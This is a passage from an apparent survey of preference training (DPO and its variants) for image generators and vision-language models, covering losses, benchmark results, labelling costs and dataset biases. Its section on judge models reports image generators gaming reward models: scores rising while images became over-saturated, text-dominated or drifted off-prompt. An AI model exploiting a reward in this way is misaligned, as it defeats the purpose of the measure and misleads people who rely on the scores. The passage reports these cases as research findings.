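SFT beat Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5 but made SDXL worse. A likely reason is that many of the dataset's images are better than SD1.5's but worse than SDXL's. SFT copies the chosen images, including their faults, whereas DPO learns from the difference between two images and can improve a model whose own images are already better than both. The harm from SFT is not certain, though. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), which presents a rival method, DMPO, reports that SFT slightly raised SDXL's PickScore, from 0.2203 to 0.2224. Diffusion-DPO still did better, at 0.2256.

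Li, Wu and colleagues argue that Pick-a-Pic's labels limit Diffusion-DPO. When they ran five automatic judges on its image pairs, all five favoured the same image in only 20.79% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. This suggests that many chosen images are better in one respect and worse in another. It doesn't show that the labels on the remaining pairs are wrong, since some of the judges measure different things by design.

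Their remedy, Poly-DPO, adds one term to the loss:

L(Poly) = −log *p* + α(1 − *p*)

Each pair's weight in training changes from (1 − *p*) to (1 − *p*)(1 + α*p*), where *p* is the modelled probability that the chosen image beats the rejected one. On Pick-a-Pic, α = 8 worked best.

| Modelled probability of the right ranking | Weight under DPO | Weight under Poly-DPO, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
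| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model confidently ranks against the label, which are also the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. Poly-DPO gives the most weight to pairs on which the model is undecided. Li, Wu and colleagues write that it also plays down pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence. But these pairs get a third of the weight of an undecided pair under Poly-DPO, up from a fifth under DPO.

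The gains were clear on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. SD1.5 scored 42.3 before training, 43.0 after Diffusion-DPO and 49.9 after Poly-DPO. The corresponding scores for SDXL were 55.6, 58.0 and 60.3. Much of the improvement came from matching each object to its requested colour, as in "a white car beside a red motorcycle". On these prompts, SDXL's score rose from 15.8 to 18.5 with Diffusion-DPO and to 31.0 with Poly-DPO.

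The same researchers also built ViPO, a dataset of a million pairs of images from recent generators, with 200,000 pairs for each of five goals: aesthetics, faithfulness to the prompt, legible text, realistic people and composition. LVLMs chose the winners. In a check with 18 people, the automatic labels matched the majority on 84.0% of image pairs, compared with 74.9% for the average person. The 74.9% figure is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives two different values, 74.7% and 87.2%, for the annotators' average agreement with the majority over images and videos together.

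On ViPO, the best value of α was close to zero, where Poly-DPO reduces to ordinary DPO, because the better pairs made the correction unnecessary. The researchers also made a deliberately easy version by swapping the rejected images between prompts. Standard DPO quickly became overconfident on it, much as mDPO learned little from rejected images unrelated to the question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of ViPO's benefit on GenEval (scored here from 0 to 1). It raised SD3.5-Medium, a newer generator, from 0.69 to 0.80, and preference training added only another 0.03. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, SFT left the score at 84.2 and preference training raised it to 87.7. The effects of SFT and preference training differed most for legible text in images from FLUX.1-dev, another recent generator. The share of words rendered correctly fell from 49% to 21% with SFT,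 then rose to 69% with preference training.

Linear-DPO changes the loss for a different reason. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that DPO's weight for each pair suits ranking but not the gradual refinement of an image, because it fades once the model has ranked the pair correctly. The gradient also contains *B* as a multiplier, which forces researchers to use tiny learning rates, such as 10⁻⁸. They remove the multiplier and replace the curved weight with a straight line:

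weight = 0.5 − 0.2 × margin, kept between 0.01 and 1

They call this a more sustained signal, but at the same *B* that is true only at the extremes. Between margins of about 1.8 and 4.6, the straight line gives a pair less weight than DPO's original curve does. Beyond 4.6, the floor of 0.01 stops the pair's weight from falling towards zero, as it would under DPO.

Linear-DPO also moves the reference model slowly towards the trained model during training. The best setting moved it 0.5% of the way at each step, and moving it 1% or more was worse than freezing it. A moving reference allows further improvement, but the KL penalty then does less to keep the trained model close to the original.

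In the table above, Linear-DPO shows a large gain over Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5 and almost none on SDXL. On another set of prompts, SDXL's HPSv3 score was 6.997 with Diffusion-DPO and 6.995 with Linear-DPO.

### Training one model to answer and to draw

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, asked whether DPO could improve Janus-Pro's image understanding and image generation at the same time. Janus-Pro uses separate encoders for the two tasks but the same language model for both. They tested the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, training small added layers (LoRA adapters) and the output layer that picks image tokens.

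For the 1,300 answer pairs, Janus-Pro answered each question about a photograph from the COCO collection twice, and a program selected the answer that shared more content with human-written captions. For the 288 output-image pairs, the chosen image was a real COCO photograph and the rejected image was the one Janus-Pro generated from the same caption. Rao and Rachuri kept an image pair only if CLIP scored the photograph as closer to the caption.

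They compared seven training strategies. Two used only one kind of pair. The other five used both, with equal weights, with PCGrad, which removes conflicts between the two gradients, or with one of three ways of giving the answers more weight. They scored answers from 0 to 6 by counting details that also appeared in the captions, and images by CLIPScore, which is 100 times the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. The table shows changes from the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

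| Training | Answers, 7B | Images, 7B | Answers, 1B | Images, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 2.49 | 26.87 | 2.57 | 25.10 |
| Answer pairs only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| Output-image pairs only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Both, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Both, PCGrad | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.48 |
| Both, weights from gradient size | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |
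| Both, weights from sequence length | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.69 |
| Both, fixed weights | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |

Training on answer pairs improved the 7B model's answers by 0.263 points and left its images essentially unchanged. None of the strategies significantly improved image generation. Two further methods, which combined or switched between separately trained adapters, did not help either.

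The improvement in answers is modest. Its p-value of 0.005 is above the stricter threshold of 0.0019 that Rao and Rachuri calculate to account for their many comparisons. Answers grew from 54 to 63 words on average, and they attribute 42% of the gain to length. The test used nearly the same scoring rule that was used to label the training pairs. On 500 questions from VQAv2, a standard benchmark with short answers, accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.4%.

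Rao and Rachuri explain the failure on images with measurements of the loss and of the gradients' direction and size. The loss fell to 0.219 with answer pairs but ended at 0.691 with output-image pairs, almost exactly its starting value of ln 2. The gradients for answers and images were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.0001 in the 7B model, so the two tasks barely conflicted. However, the image gradients were about 14 times larger in the 7B model and 11 times larger in the 1B model. Rao and Rachuri attribute this mainly to length, since an image has 576 tokens and an answer only 30 to 100. With equal weights, the answers therefore contributed about 7% of the combined gradient.

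The image gradients are larger, but correcting for this recovered little of the lost improvement in answers. The best of the three weighting methods gained 0.04 points on the 7B model, compared with 0.26 for answer pairs alone. If the larger gradients were the main obstacle, rebalancing them should have helped much more.

### Is there a structural limit?

Rao and Rachuri suspect that tokens themselves prevent DPO from improving images. In their view, quality is a property of the whole image, but DPO splits it into 576 small contributions, each carrying almost no information about quality. They expect the same limit even with more than 10,000 pairs, but they did not test this.

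Their measurements do not establish such a limit. The loss starts at ln 2 whatever the pairs contain, so a loss that stays there shows only that training has not separated the pairs. The model may still give the chosen and rejected images different probabilities. Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities also loses no information about the whole picture, because each token's probability depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the sum the exact log-probability of the entire image.

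The large gradients also suggest that each pair carries more than a negligible signal, since a pair whose two images had the same effect on the model would have a gradient near zero. But the gradients of successive image pairs pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.006 compared with 0.040 for answers, so updates from different image pairs largely cancelled out. Larger batches could average out some of this noise, but Rao and Rachuri trained on one pair at a time for 1,000 steps. The same settings worked for answers but may have been too weak for images.

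Experiments with more data on the same model family did find improvements. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Janus-Pro on 20,000 output-image pairs in batches of 128. It used adapters of the same size as Rao and Rachuri's and a learning rate ten times higher, and its 7B model processed about 100 times as many pairs, counting repeats. Janus-Pro made the pairs itself from prompts that differed in one detail, such as a colour or a missing object, then checked the images by answering questions about them.

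On T2I-CompBench++, which tests objects, attributes and positions, the 7B model's colour score rose from 0.52 to 0.86 and the 1B model's from 0.35 to 0.83. The training prompts resembled those of this benchmark. On GenEval, whose prompts they did not resemble, the 7B model's score rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Oh and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, and added a supervised term. Without that term, SimPO still raised the 7B model's average attribute score from 0.418 to 0.779. Ordinary DPO can also work. In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) used it successfully to train Janus-Pro on 5,600 pairs.

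Using real photographs as the chosen images probably made Rao and Rachuri's task harder. Janus-Pro would almost never produce the tokens of a real photograph, so these pairs resemble the expert corrections that DPO barely learns from in text. Photographs also differ from generated pictures in texture and lighting, which have little to do with the caption. Rao and Rachuri checked for this by training on 153 pairs in which Janus-Pro had made both images, and CLIPScore still fell by 0.16. The photographs are therefore probably not the only cause, but this test used even less data.

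CLIPScore may also have missed an improvement. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that CLIPScore can overlook failures of realism and fine composition. The standard errors for the 7B model allow for a true gain of nearly half a point from output-image pairs, about a quarter of the gap between the untrained 1B and 7B models. But a better measure would probably not have shown that the training succeeded, because PickScore and a measure of resemblance to real photographs showed no improvement either, and the model's probabilities had hardly changed.

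Training on output-image pairs lowered the 1B model's CLIPScore by 0.97, about three standard errors if its scores vary as much as the larger model's. The pairs evidently changed its images, although for the worse, which is harder to reconcile with a limit on learning. Given this and the gains from larger datasets, the null result is evidence about a small training run, not about token-based generators in general.

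### Evaluating generators with judge models

Most of the gains for diffusion models are measured by judge models, which are often not independent of the generator's training data. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so a generator trained on the same dataset may score higher because both models learned the quirks of the people who chose the images. New test prompts do not solve this problem, because the judge scores the new images using the same learned preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues' test of SD3-Medium has a similar weakness, because they trained the generator on part of HPDv3 and measured its win rate with HPSv3, which was trained on the same dataset.

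*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* recommends judges trained on human choices over CLIPScore and purely aesthetic scores. These judges are probably better measures of what people like, but PickScore, one of them, was not much better than guessing on the difficult pairs in MMRB2. A difference of 0.001 in average PickScore is therefore weak evidence that people would notice an improvement.

Automatic scores can also worsen after training even when people prefer the resulting images. After DPO, Emu3's GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.64, and its FID, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, worsened from 12.8 to 19.3. Human raters nevertheless judged the images better and closer to the prompts. The developers suggest that their preference data emphasised overall beauty, which the automatic tests do not measure. DMPO slightly lowered SDXL's aesthetic score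 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, from 5.99 to 5.94, but people in a user study preferred its images to those of every other method compared.

The more serious risk is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), HPSv2's scores kept rising under ordinary GRPO while the images became severely over-saturated after about 160 steps. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator rewarded for producing text that a text-recognition program could read. It reached a perfect score by making the text dominate the picture, losing detail and following the prompt less closely. People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between this method and its rivals.

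Tracking a second score can sometimes reveal the problem. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tracked PickScore while training a generator against a different reward model. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people who weren't in the prompt and drifting towards an anime style.

Offline DPO gives a generator less opportunity to exploit a judge, because the pairs are fixed and no judge scores its new images during training. A judge's biases can still enter through the labels. Tong and colleagues had an HPS judge pick the best and worst of several images for each prompt. Janus-Pro scored 78.0 on GenEval before training, 77.3 after DPO with 4 images per prompt, and 75.3 with 16. Choosing from more images may have exaggerated the judge's preferences, but the drop is small and the results for intermediate numbers of images were uneven.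 Without the judge's own scores or human ratings of the same images, the drop is only suggestive evidence of over-optimisation.

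## What do chosen and rejected pairs cost, and how many are needed?

In 2023, having a person compare two answers cost about 30 cents, while GPT-4V could label a pair for less than a tenth of a cent. Few papers publish prices, and those that do usually count only the labelling. Each pair also needs an image, a question, at least one candidate answer and often some checking. The cheapest pairs tend to have faults that a model can exploit, so the price per pair is a poor predictor of how much it costs to improve a model.

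### Human comparisons and corrections

Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for the 10,000 comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF, or $0.30 each. The questions came from LLaVA conversations that the team held back from training, and the answers came from its own fine-tuned model, so neither needed new human work. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the price of the same labels as $0.50 each in a table, and its text implies about $0.18, but Sun and colleagues' own figure is more reliable.

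Some of these labels may be wrong. One of the worked examples for the crowdworkers, as printed in the paper, labels the first answer as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation below it describes an error only in that answer.

Sun and colleagues also got more use out of each label than DPO would have, because their reward model then scored new answers to about 72,000 questions. On its own, this reward model missed many hallucinations, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench after reinforcement learning. The score rose to 2.1 when the researchers also gave the reward model human-written captions and explanations from existing datasets. Earlier projects had paid for those captions and explanations, so the $3,000 does not include them.

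Yu and colleagues collected fewer items but asked annotators to do more work on each. The annotators rewrote the errors in 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words after correction. The paper doesn't report what this cost. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700 items for the dataset, perhaps because it counts a later release. Labelling errors takes less work than rewriting them. According to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), M-HalDetect has 16,000 examples with hallucinations labelled clause by clause. Yu and colleagues object that such labels show a model what not to write without supplying the correct version.

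A correction may be worth a much higher price than a comparison. When Yu and colleagues trained their base model, Muffin, on each kind of data, 200 corrections gave about the same hallucination rate as 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. Those comparisons would cost $660 at $0.30 each, so the corrections would be cheaper at any price below $3.30 each. The test favours the corrections, though, because they were made to Muffin's own answers, while LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons used another model's answers.

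*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger human-labelled set, with more than 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 questions on images, videos and safety. Over 50 annotators worked on it for two months, and eight experts checked their work. The paper reports the number of people and the time they spent, but not the cost in dollars. The 9,575 questions that called for long answers about images took more than eight minutes each on average, or nearly 1,280 hours in total for about a third of the dataset.

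Ranking several answers at once reduces the time needed per pair. Four models answered each image question, and a full ranking of four answers yields six pairs, so eight minutes comes to 80 seconds per pair. When every answer was poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when every answer was good, they deliberately added an error to one, so that these questions also yielded usable pairs.

The annotators also wrote down their reasons, which helped in training a judge model. A judge trained on the pairs alone ranked all the answers to a question correctly about half the time. Training it to write the annotators' reasons before scoring improved this by about 5%, and training it on longer versions written by GPT-4o improved it by 17%. The test has only 170 pairs, but it suggests that it is worth asking annotators who have already studied an image to write a few extra words.

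### Labels from models

VLFeedback replaced human annotators with GPT-4V, which scored four answers to each instruction for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Li and colleagues report that this cost $0.004 per instruction, which comes to about $330 for 82,400 instructions. The scores yielded 399,400 pairs, so each pair cost about $0.0008, roughly 1/360 as much as a human comparison for LLaVA-RLHF.

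The mDPO paper gives the size of this dataset as 80,000 pairs, but 80,000 is the number of instructions. It also calls the dataset Silkie. That is the name of the model that Li and colleagues trained on the dataset, and the title of an earlier paper on the same work (2023).

The $330 excludes the cost of generating the answers. Twelve LVLMs, including GPT-4V, wrote at least four answers per instruction, or about 330,000 in total. Training took up to 20 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with less than one hour on eight for RLHF-V. At this price, labels may no longer be the largest expense.

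HA-DPO requires detailed human annotations of the images and uses GPT-4 for corrections and rewriting. The newer Re-Align used the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Xing and colleagues say the entire preference dataset cost about $90. They spent about $30 more on GPT-4 to grade the trained models on two benchmarks. For generated images, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports large savings in labour and time from using GPT-4 Vision as the labeller.

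RLAIF-V does not use a commercial model. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) groups it with methods that sample several answers, rank them with rules or LVLMs, and keep the most useful pairs. The expense is then for computing time.

Whether a model's labels are good enough depends on how different the answers are. In a check of 200 VLFeedback pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did much worse than human experts at comparing answers in MM-RLHF. Both results can be right, because VLFeedback mixes answers from strong and weak models, so many of its pairs have a clear winner, while all the answers in MM-RLHF came from strong models. The MM-RLHF test also counts its own annotators' rankings as correct, which gives people an advantage.

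### Pairs that need no labeller

A pair needs no labeller if the way researchers make it determines which side is better. mDPO does this with random crops, and VaPR does it with text. In VaPR, Wadhawan and colleagues use an existing answer as the chosen one and have GPT-4o change a detail to produce the rejected one. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image". GPT-4o never sees the image, because the researchers trust its understanding of text more than an LVLM's understanding of images.

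Swetha, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SMPRO*, build their preference data using only the model they want to train. It answers each question nine times, three with the original image and three with each of two noisy versions. They rank answers based on clearer images above those based on noisier ones.

| Dataset | Questions and images | Candidate answers | Labelling | Filtering and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
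| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 existing conversations | Its own fine-tuned model | Crowdworkers, $3,000 | – |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 prompts, existing or written by GPT-4 | Muffin | People rewrite errors | – |
| MM-RLHF | 30,000 chosen from over 10 million | Three or four large models | Over 50 people for two months | Eight experts |
| VLFeedback | 82,400 existing instructions | At least four of 12 LVLMs | GPT-4V, about $330 | Ties removed |
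| VaPR | 30,000 from a pool of about 270,000 | Existing answers and GPT-4o's edits | None | People check 500 pairs |
| SMPRO | Existing questions | Nine answers from the model itself | None | – |

Every dataset in the table starts at least partly from questions and images that others had collected. VaPR also takes its correct answers from LLaVA's instruction data, so errors in that data become errors in the chosen answers. VaPR's reviewers checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria. If the rest are similar, about 900 of the 30,000 pairs do not meet them. Some edits are also hard to verify. In one published example, GPT-4o changes pouring rain to a light drizzle, and a photograph may not show which is right.

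### Length and style give the label away

A model can learn a preference from cues such as length and style, without using the image. Wadhawan and colleagues measured both cues in five datasets, using edit distance for style. Edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Average edit distance, words | Average difference in length, tokens |
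|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR, which uses a model's own answers | 97 | 27 |

In about three-quarters of POVID's pairs, the rejected answer is longer, by 13 tokens on average, so a model could rank many of the pairs correctly just by preferring short answers. HA-DPO's rewriting step gives both answers the same style, but they still differ by about 49 words.

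VaPR also guards against a subtler clue. If GPT-4o always changed colours to blue, the word "blue" would mark an answer as rejected. VaPR therefore keeps a list of GPT-4o's most frequent replacements, updates it after every ten edits, and forbids the words on it. It also balances questions whose correct answer is "yes" with those whose answer is "no", because LVLMs tend to say "yes" too often.

VaPR raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 43.8 to 46.0, while POVID's released model averaged 44.8. About half of VaPR's gain came from LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a benchmark of open-ended answers, and its POPE score fell from 85.9 to 85.4. The two datasets also differ in size and in their questions, so VaPR's better-matched pairs may not explain the whole difference. Supervised training on VaPR's chosen answers alone lowered the scores on all ten benchmarks, so the gain must have come from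 the contrast with the edited answers. This is expected, because the chosen answers come from data that LLaVA had already seen.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on VLFeedback's answers, but replaced GPT-4V's scores with labels that depended entirely on a superficial feature. When they always preferred the longest answer, the model's score on the perception half of MME, a general benchmark, fell from 1,439 to 1,334. When they always preferred GPT-4V's answer, the score fell to 1,210, because the model wrote detailed answers where the test required a fixed format. When they used GPT-4V's scores as labels, it rose to 1,540.

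### Too easy, too similar, or too biased

Negatives can be too easy even when they are factually well chosen. During training on POVID, the model soon ranked every pair correctly, after which further DPO on those pairs had little effect. Wadhawan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned from length and style, though the inserted errors may also have been easy to detect. Accuracy on VaPR rose more slowly and did not reach 100%.

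About 20% of the pairs in SIMA, a method that uses a model's own answers, are duplicates, and the model ranked only about half of the pairs correctly in training, no better than guessing. Wadhawan and colleagues argue that near-identical answers amplify noise, which may be true of answers that differ by a word or two. Exact duplicates waste computing time but have no effect on the model under DPO, because the push on the chosen answer and the push on the rejected one cancel.

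A labeller's bias is harder to detect because it affects the labels and not the answers. GPT-4V gave its own answers in VLFeedback an average of 4.70 out of 5, and no other model averaged above 3.95. Li and colleagues read this as evidence that GPT-4V is the strongest model. It probably was, but a bias towards its own writing would produce the same result. They also warn that GPT-4V may be biased towards wordy answers even when these are inaccurate. It also looks odd that LLaVA-v1.5-13B averaged 3.06 and the smaller 7B version 3.95, since the larger model does better on nearly all of the benchmarks in the VaPR paper.

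### Pairs that suit only one model

A set of pairs that helps one model may help another much less. RLHF-V's method cut Muffin's overall hallucination rate from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 26%. About half of this reduction came from supervised training on questions with human answers, and the rest from the preference stage. When Yu and colleagues applied the same data and method to LLaVA, the relative fall was only 5.9%. A correction is most useful to a model that makes the same mistake, and LLaVA did not always make the same mistakes as Muffin.

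Answers can also be too detailed for the model that learns from them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed image descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but its hallucination rate rose back to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's starting rate. It had learned to write in as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to recognise as much in the images. This was supervised training, which has no rejected answers to restrain the model, so DPO might do less damage with the same descriptions.

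Training on a model's own answers avoids both problems but limits what a weak model can learn. Zhang and colleagues report that small LVLMs struggle to improve from their own outputs, and the results for SMPRO are consistent with this. Its 7-billion-parameter version improved from 418 to 452 on the cognition half of MME and from 61.7% to 63.2% on MMStar, a general question-answering test. The 0.5-billion-parameter version improved from 240 to 254 on MME but did not improve on MMStar.

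### More than two answers per question

Once a model has written several answers, ranking them gives more comparisons than picking one winner and one loser. SMPRO's nine answers form three groups of three. Each answer should beat every answer in a worse group, which gives 27 comparisons. SMPRO treats answers within a group as equal because it has no reliable way to order them.

The loss uses a sorting procedure that compares neighbouring answers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It compares them by the same log-ratio that DPO uses. To make training possible, each swap is a matter of degree:

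f(d) = 0.5 + arctan(βd) / π

Here *d* is the difference between two answers' log-ratios, and β sets how sharply the swap changes with *d*. The procedure then gives each answer a probability of landing in each of the nine places, and the loss is low if answers to the original image are likely to land in the top three. Swetha and colleagues write that this reduces to DPO when there are two groups with one answer each. The two losses then have the same form, but they are not identical because SMPRO uses the arctangent where DPO uses σ.

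The third level of quality seems to matter more than the number of answers. On the cognition half of MME, the smallest model scored 240 before training and 238 after training on nine answers split into two levels, with three in one and six in the other. It scored 254 with nine answers split equally into three levels, and 243 with five answers split into three levels. These differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

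Labelling answers by the amount of noise in the image can put them in the wrong group. More noise usually makes an answer worse, but a model can often tell that a scene is outdoors even through heavy noise, and its correct answer then ends up in the lowest group. An answer to the original image can also contain a hallucination and still be labelled as one of the best.

Zhang and colleagues use human rankings in a similar way. They train on every pair of answers with different ranks and give each pair its own value of β:

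β(δ) = β₀ × [1 + *w* × (1 − e^(−*k*δ))]

Here δ is the gap between the judge model's scores for the two answers, *w* sets how far β can rise, and *k* sets how quickly. Raising β is meant to give clear-cut pairs more influence, but it does this only at first. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles a pair's initial push on the model. The push also fades sooner, and after a relative shift of about 9 in log-probability it is weaker than with the lower β.

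### Selecting pairs for an image generator

The choice of pairs can matter even when their number stays the same. Wang, Zang and colleagues tested this by using their judge UnifiedReward to select pairs of output images for SDXL under a fixed training budget.

| Selection of pairs | PickScore of SDXL's images |
|---|---|
| No training | 57.82 |
| Random | 58.32 |
| Pair ranking only | 62.94 |
| Pair ranking and individual scores | 68.28 |

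Random pairs produced about 5% of the full method's gain. In the full method, the judge first picks the better image in each pair, then scores the images one by one so that the researchers can train on the best winners and the worst losers. These scores are comparable only with each other, because they use a different scale from the PickScores of around 0.22 for SDXL in other papers.

PickScore is itself a judge model and may share UnifiedReward's biases. The fixed budget also covers only training, so it leaves out the images that are generated and scored to select extreme pairs but never used to train the generator.

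### More pairs or better ones?

The number of pairs a model needs depends on what they are meant to change. A few hundred careful corrections reduced hallucination in an older model, and Yu and colleagues' results were still improving at 1,400. Li and colleagues needed far more pairs to improve broader abilities. After training on about 80,000 pairs, a fifth of the VLFeedback dataset, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 45.1 on MM-Vet, a test of combined skills, slightly below its starting score of 45.7. With the whole dataset, it reached 49.9.

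Li and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a critical mass of pairs and that returns do not diminish beyond it. But the curve may partly reflect training length. If every run made three passes over its data, as the main one did, the smaller runs also had fewer training steps. The critical mass is not universal, since LLaVA models improved substantially with just 3,000 of VaPR's pairs.

VaPR's scaling experiment compares 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 pairs. LLaVA-v1.5 made most of its gains with the smallest set, while the stronger Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL improved only modestly at that size and benefited more from the larger ones. With all 30,000 pairs, the average gain was 6.5% for LLaVA and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Results from LLaVA-v1.5 therefore probably overstate how efficient preference data is for current models. The loss also matters, since Bunny improved with more data under mDPO but not under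 ordinary DPO.

In the most direct comparison of human and machine labels, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on either 1,400 of RLHF-V's human corrections or the machine-labelled best and worst answers to 1,400 VLFeedback instructions. Labelling those answers would have cost less than $6. The human corrections reduced hallucination but lowered the scores on MM-Vet and on MME's cognition half. The machine-labelled pairs raised the scores on MM-Vet and on MME's perception half but did not reduce hallucination. Li and colleagues conclude that AI labels bring more comprehensive improvements. That is true of these two sets, but RLHF-V's annotators corrected only hallucinations, so the result may have more to do with what the labels were about than with who made them.

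Cheaper labellers can work almost as well as expensive ones if the task is narrow enough. When Wadhawan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-32B, models trained on 10,000 of its edits achieved 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's. That figure compares final scores rather than improvements, so for a model that gains only 1.5%, losing 1% of the final score would erase about two-thirds of the gain.

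MM-RLHF gives only weak evidence of how much of a large human-labelled set is necessary. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues ran their smaller experiments on a fifth of the data and expected the results to differ only slightly from those with the full set. If they were right, about 24,000 pairs would have been enough for most of the benefit, and much of the two months of human work added little.

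## Do preferences learned on one image carry over to questions about several?

Preferences learned on one image carry over unreliably to questions about several. Liu and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B trained with POVID, in which each preference pair concerns a single image. It averaged 52.5 on seven single-image tests, up from 51.6 for the original model, but 30.7 on five multi-image tests, down from 40.4.

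| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Single-image average | MMMU | BLINK | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | MVBench | Multi-image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 52.1 | 36.0 | 40.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 48.0 | 34.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| HA-DPO | 51.3 | 35.8 | 38.6 | 34.6 | 51.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| POVID | 52.5 | 35.2 | 19.9 | 37.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 30.7 |
| MIA-DPO | 51.7 | 36.3 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 39.5 | 43.4 |

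The five tests differ in format and size. MMMU has college-level questions, some about one image and some about several, and MVBench uses videos. Mantis-Eval has only 217 questions, so each one is worth almost half a percentage point.

### A lost skill or unreadable answers?

POVID's fall comes almost entirely from BLINK and NLVR2. On the other three tests, it averaged 37.5, compared with 37.7 for the original model. If POVID had become worse at handling several images in general, its scores on those three tests should have fallen noticeably too.

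The NLVR2 score of 21.4% is also too low to be explained by a loss of skill alone. NLVR2 questions are true-or-false, so guessing gives about 50%. A model that always gave a valid answer would have to pick the wrong one nearly four times out of five to score this low, which it could hardly do without recognising the right one. The BLINK score of 19.9% is below chance too, since guessing would give 25% even if every question had four options.

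A more likely explanation is that the scoring program could not read many of the answers and counted them as wrong. If the readable answers were right half the time, a score of 21.4% would mean that about 57% of the answers were unreadable. Liu and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes gave irrelevant text instead of an option, so they ended each question on BLINK, NLVR2 and Mantis-Eval with an instruction such as "Return the choice directly." Both of POVID's collapses were on tests with this instruction. But POVID lost only 4.1 points on Mantis-Eval, which also had the instruction, and the paper gives no count of unreadable answers, so this explanation is a guess.

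The results of the other two single-image methods are more typical. HA-DPO left the multi-image average almost unchanged, and LLaVA-RLHF lowered it by 1.3 points. Both gained a little on BLINK but lost 7 to 12 points on Mantis-Eval. Training on their preference pairs made the model more truthful about single images, but this helped little with questions about several images.

### Making multi-image pairs from single-image data

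Liu and colleagues designed MIA-DPO to fill this gap without collecting new images or labels. They describe two errors that occur only with several images. In "sequence confusion" the model answers about the wrong image, and in "element interference" it mixes up details from different images. MIA-DPO induces both errors and uses the resulting answers as the rejected ones.

1. Take a question, an image and a known answer from LLaVA's instruction data.
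2. Add unrelated images in one of three layouts: a sequence of two to five separate images, a numbered grid of two to nine images merged into one picture, or an inset, with one image at about half size in the centre of another.
3. Reword the question to say which image it is about.
4. Have the model answer, and measure how much of its attention went to that image.
5. If the share is at or below a threshold, use the model's answer as the rejected one and the known answer as the chosen one.
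6. Remove pairs that look like noise, about 5% of the total.

Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes when the model produces a word. The test in the fifth step uses the ratio

R(y) = A(target) / A(total)

where A(target) is the attention on the image in question and A(total) is the attention on all the images. The thresholds for sequences are 0.7 for two images, 0.6 for three, and 0.5 for four or five. For grids they fall from 0.7 with two images to 0.4 with six or nine, and for insets the threshold is 0.6. Liu and colleagues chose these values after plotting how the model's attention was distributed. They found that the images differed most clearly in the middle layers of the network.

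Suppose the original item is a photograph of a white car with the question "What colour is the car?" and the answer "White". The program puts a picture of birds before the photograph and one of a red motorcycle after it, and changes the question to "What colour is the car in Image 2?" The model answers "The car is red", with 10% of its attention on the birds, 35% on the car and 55% on the motorcycle. R is 0.35, which is below 0.6, so the program uses "The car is red" as the rejected answer and "White" as the chosen one.

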